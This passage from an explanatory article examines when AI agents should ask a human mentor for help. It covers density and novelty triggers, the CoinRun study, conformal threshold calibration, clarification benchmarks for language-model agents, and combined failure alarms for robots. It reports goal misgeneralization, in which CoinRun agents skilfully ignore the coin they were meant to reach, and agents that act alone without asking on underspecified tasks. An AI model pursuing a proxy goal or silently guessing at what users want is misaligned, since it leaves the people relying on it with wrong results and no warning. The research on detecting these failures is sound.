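The agent should ask about the tablet, even though it is almost always right about it, and act alone on the sock, even though it is often wrong. Even a density score that tracked p_A perfectly would therefore rank these two decisions in the wrong order for asking.

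An engineer who knows the stakes could use labelled examples to measure the agent's error rate, p_A, at each density level, then have the agent ask wherever p_A exceeds p_M + c/s. For the tablets, that limit is 0.02%. To confirm with 95% confidence that the error rate at a single density level is below 0.02%, the engineer would need about 15,000 labelled examples from that level without a mistake. There are no labelled examples for truly novel inputs.

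### The moved coin

The CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues tested several triggers on an agent with a known flaw. In CoinRun, a video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

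Trinh and colleagues gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for one step. They tested each trigger on 1,000 levels and compared triggers at equal rates of asking, so they didn't have to decide how heavily to penalize each question.

The first five scores were based on the agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy. All five beat never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and seldom when it met the coin on the way. It also asked on the new levels at very close to the rate set on the training levels, so moving the coin had hardly changed the scores overall.

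They then used an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. This distance serves the same purpose as a density, though it isn't literally one. The detector did better than the action probabilities when applied to features from the agent's penultimate layer, but only barely better when applied to the raw picture.

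Neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking did about as well as the detector that used features, and that detector's questions showed no connection with the coin's appearance. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions work because they are spread over the level, so the mentor can steer the agent before it passes the coin.

To find out how much better asking could be, they trained trigger policies on the test levels themselves, which an engineer usually can't do in practice. Both of these policies far outperformed every other trigger, and even the mentor playing alone. They differed in when they asked:

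| What the trigger policy saw | Steps with a question, coin present | Steps with a question, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's late-layer features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received only features tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a policy can fail to use information that its features contain. Garrepalli's oracle, here a classifier trained to tell from the features whether a coin is present, would test the conclusion directly.

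However, missing information about the coin can't fully explain the detector's poor result. The features contained enough information for a good trigger, since asking near ledges worked very well. Ledges are common in training, so an anomaly detector has no basis for flagging them and could not find the places where help was most useful.

Changing the training data may be an easier remedy than improving the trigger. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. This remedy requires someone to realize, before training, that the coin's position should vary.

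### Other games and language-model agents

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It subtracted a fixed penalty for every step on which the mentor acted and averaged the results over a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking, with its probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's action outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. A trigger policy trained on the test environment brought large gains, also in ten. Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector tested, so the results are weaker evidence against a well-fitted density such as DDU's.

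Language-model agents often lack a different kind of knowledge, namely what the user wants. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The agent could recover a detail only by asking a simulated human about it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models from early 2026, solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had every detail, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. It found 61% of the altered details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask.

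One database task asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The request is ordinary, so its features could easily lie in a dense region, but more general training data would not reveal the cut-off this user has in mind. Many gaps also appear only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps with access to the database and 11% without it, so a score computed once from the initial request would come too early.

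Models also differ in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

An agent that asks often may be asking needless questions, and a benchmark can't reveal this if every task is missing necessary information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore leaves half of its tasks complete and removes details from the rest, such as the colour of an item to buy.

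Even a model's own stated beliefs can be a weak trigger for asking. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that models asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out over which puzzle piece a partner meant. But a threshold on that spread did not cleanly predict which pieces the models would place wrongly.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) doesn't use uncertainty scores. Its agent asks for help after failing at part of a task more than three times in a row. This rule is sensible where failures do little harm and are easy to see, but an agent that dispenses tablets could harm a patient before it asks for help.

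### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the density scores of familiar inputs. If those inputs are the training examples and the network has fitted them closely, new familiar inputs tend to get lower density scores than the training examples, and the agent asks more often than planned.

Conformal calibration solves this problem with n familiar inputs that neither the network nor the density has used. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this procedure for any outlier score. With density as the score, it has three steps:

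1. Compute the density of each held-out input.
2. For a new input, count the held-out inputs whose density is no higher, and set p = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
3. Ask if p ≤ α.

If the new input is exchangeable with the n held-out inputs, its density is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the agent asks with probability at most α. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 5%, it asks when at most 49 of them have equal or lower density. This bound holds for any score, even a random number, so it can't show that the score is any good.

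The bound also holds only on average over the held-out sets an engineer might draw. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points if n = 99 and 0.7 if n = 999. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

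No such bound exists for misses. If a novel input gets the same features as familiar inputs, its p-value behaves like theirs, and the agent asks about it only 5% of the time. The bound also doesn't hold within subgroups. In the earlier example of a rare group, the overall rate of 5% was an average of 4% for the majority and essentially 100% for the minority.

The opposite error is also possible, because a payment can be common in general but highly unusual for a particular group of customers, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*. They compare each case mainly with held-out cases from similar circumstances. This leaves fewer cases for each comparison, so they also use the incoming data to partly make up for the loss.

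The threshold needs a further adjustment for robots because they check the score many times in each run. If a robot checked 200 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 87% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrate on whole successful runs, which bounds the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. They note that this doesn't guarantee that failures will be detected. They had only ten calibration runs for each of their two real-world tasks. With so few, a conformal threshold can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, unless it is set so that the alarm never sounds.

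All these methods fix how often the agent asks without considering the value of asking. Danesh and colleagues instead choose the threshold by simulating deployment without the real mentor. They train an intentionally weak copy of the agent, let the original agent act as its mentor on the training tasks, and keep the threshold that gives the highest reward after subtracting penalties for asking. Even a perfect threshold would have improved the results little in most environments, so the triggers themselves were the main limitation.

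### One day of questions

Suppose an agent meets 10,000 ordinary inputs in a day, all of which it can handle, and 10 novel ones, which it can't. Its threshold flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Half of the novel inputs fall in dense regions, so the threshold misses them.

| | Agent asks | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary inputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| 10 novel inputs | 5 | 5 |

The mentor receives 505 requests, of which 5 are useful, or about 1 in 100, and 5 mistakes still happen without warning. If each answer takes a minute, the mentor spends more than eight hours on the day's questions. This is better than never asking only if each useful request prevents a loss worth more than 101 minutes of the mentor's time.

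Changing the threshold does little to reduce the misses. Suppose the five unnoticed inputs have the same scores as ordinary ones. Flagging 20% of ordinary inputs instead of 5% would add 1,500 questions a day and catch, on average, less than one of the five. Flagging only 1% would remove 400 questions a day and might still catch all five inputs the agent catches now, if they lie far from the data.

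A mentor who finds 99 questions in 100 needless may start to approve the agent's proposals without checking them. The 5 useful questions would then lose much of their value, and the mentor's error rate, p_M, would depend on how often the agent asks.

### What the answers do to the score

In the CoinRun study, the agent carried out the action the mentor gave it but did not learn from it, so it would have asked again in the same situation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn from the mentor's answers so that it needs less help over time.

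If an engineer adds the day's inputs to the density estimate but doesn't retrain the agent on the answers, the density rises even though the agent has learned nothing about what to do. The engineer should therefore retrain the agent and test it on similar inputs before letting a higher density stop it from asking.

Even after proper retraining, a fitted Gaussian can lower the distance score in regions where no questions have been answered. Suppose a class has mean 0 and variance 1 along some feature direction, and the mentor's answers add 1% more examples near +10. As with the earlier subgroup hidden inside a class, refitting roughly doubles the variance. The squared Mahalanobis distance at +10 falls from 100 to about 50, but it also falls to about 52 at −10, where nobody has answered a question. Giving the new examples their own component, or using a kernel density estimate, would avoid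 this.

The mentor also answers only the inputs that the agent flagged. The agent selected these inputs for their low density, so adding them to the held-out set would break exchangeability. The mentor gives no answers for the five silent misses, so retraining on the mentor's answers can't be expected to correct them.

Having the agent also ask about a random 1% of the inputs it doesn't flag would help with both problems. The mentor would get about 95 more questions a day. These would reveal a silent miss only about once every 20 days, but they would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate among unflagged inputs, which the flagged inputs can't provide.

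### Adding a second signal

Suppose the agent has a second alarm that flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 80% of novel ones, independently of density. The day's figures then depend heavily on how the engineer combines the two:

| Rule | Requests | Useful catches | Silent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 505 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask if both alarms sound | 29 | 4 | 6 |
| Ask if either alarm sounds | 984 | 9 | 1 |

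Requiring both signals before the agent asks removes most needless questions, but the agent still won't ask about an input that the density score fails to flag. The second signal can catch that input only if it is allowed to trigger a question by itself.

Römer and colleagues tested both rules on robots. Their novelty score measures how badly a network imitates a fixed random network after training on the features of successful runs. The imitation is worse on unfamiliar features. Their second signal is the entropy of many actions sampled from the robot's policy. Averaged over five tasks, balanced accuracy (the mean of the shares of failures and successes judged correctly) was 67% for novelty, 74% for action entropy and 78% when both had to agree. With the same type of threshold, requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful runs undisturbed, while accepting either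 signal caught every failure but left only 5% of successful runs undisturbed. A version of Sirius-Fleet's distance to cluster centres had a balanced accuracy of 61%.

Sampled actions show disagreement within one policy, not among separately trained networks. In tests by Postels and colleagues, an ensemble of such networks predicted errors much better than density did, though an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share.

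In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine two alarms so that either can trigger a warning. One uses a Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features, and the other measures whether a robot's successive plans contradict each other. They conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but across 12 pairings of robot model and real-world task, plan consistency alone had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than the combination in five and a lower one in four. The distance mainly adds earlier warnings, which matter if a human needs time to step in. Both alarms can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions.

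Richer inputs also help, provided that the trigger is trained to detect what matters in them. When Danesh and colleagues trained trigger policies on the test environments, those given raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal representations in 15 of 19 environments. Deep SVDD in CoinRun, by contrast, did worse with the raw picture than with the features. The picture contained the coin but also much irrelevant detail.

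A third option is to learn from past failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a robot model's internal features to predict whether the current run will fail. On tasks absent from the detector's training, its average AUROC was 78%, versus 67% for a Mahalanobis distance that also used the failed runs. On familiar tasks the two were nearly equal, at 81% and 80%. The advantage on new tasks came from two of the four test settings, and the distance did slightly better in the other two. Still, the same features can evidently contain information about failure that distance doesn't extract. But someone has to collect the failures, which may be dangerous or expensive.

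Language models can also learn when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This reward gives every gap in a task the same value, so the model doesn't learn which gaps would be most harmful to guess about. An engineer could make the decision to ask depend on the stakes by weighting each gap by the loss from a wrong guess.
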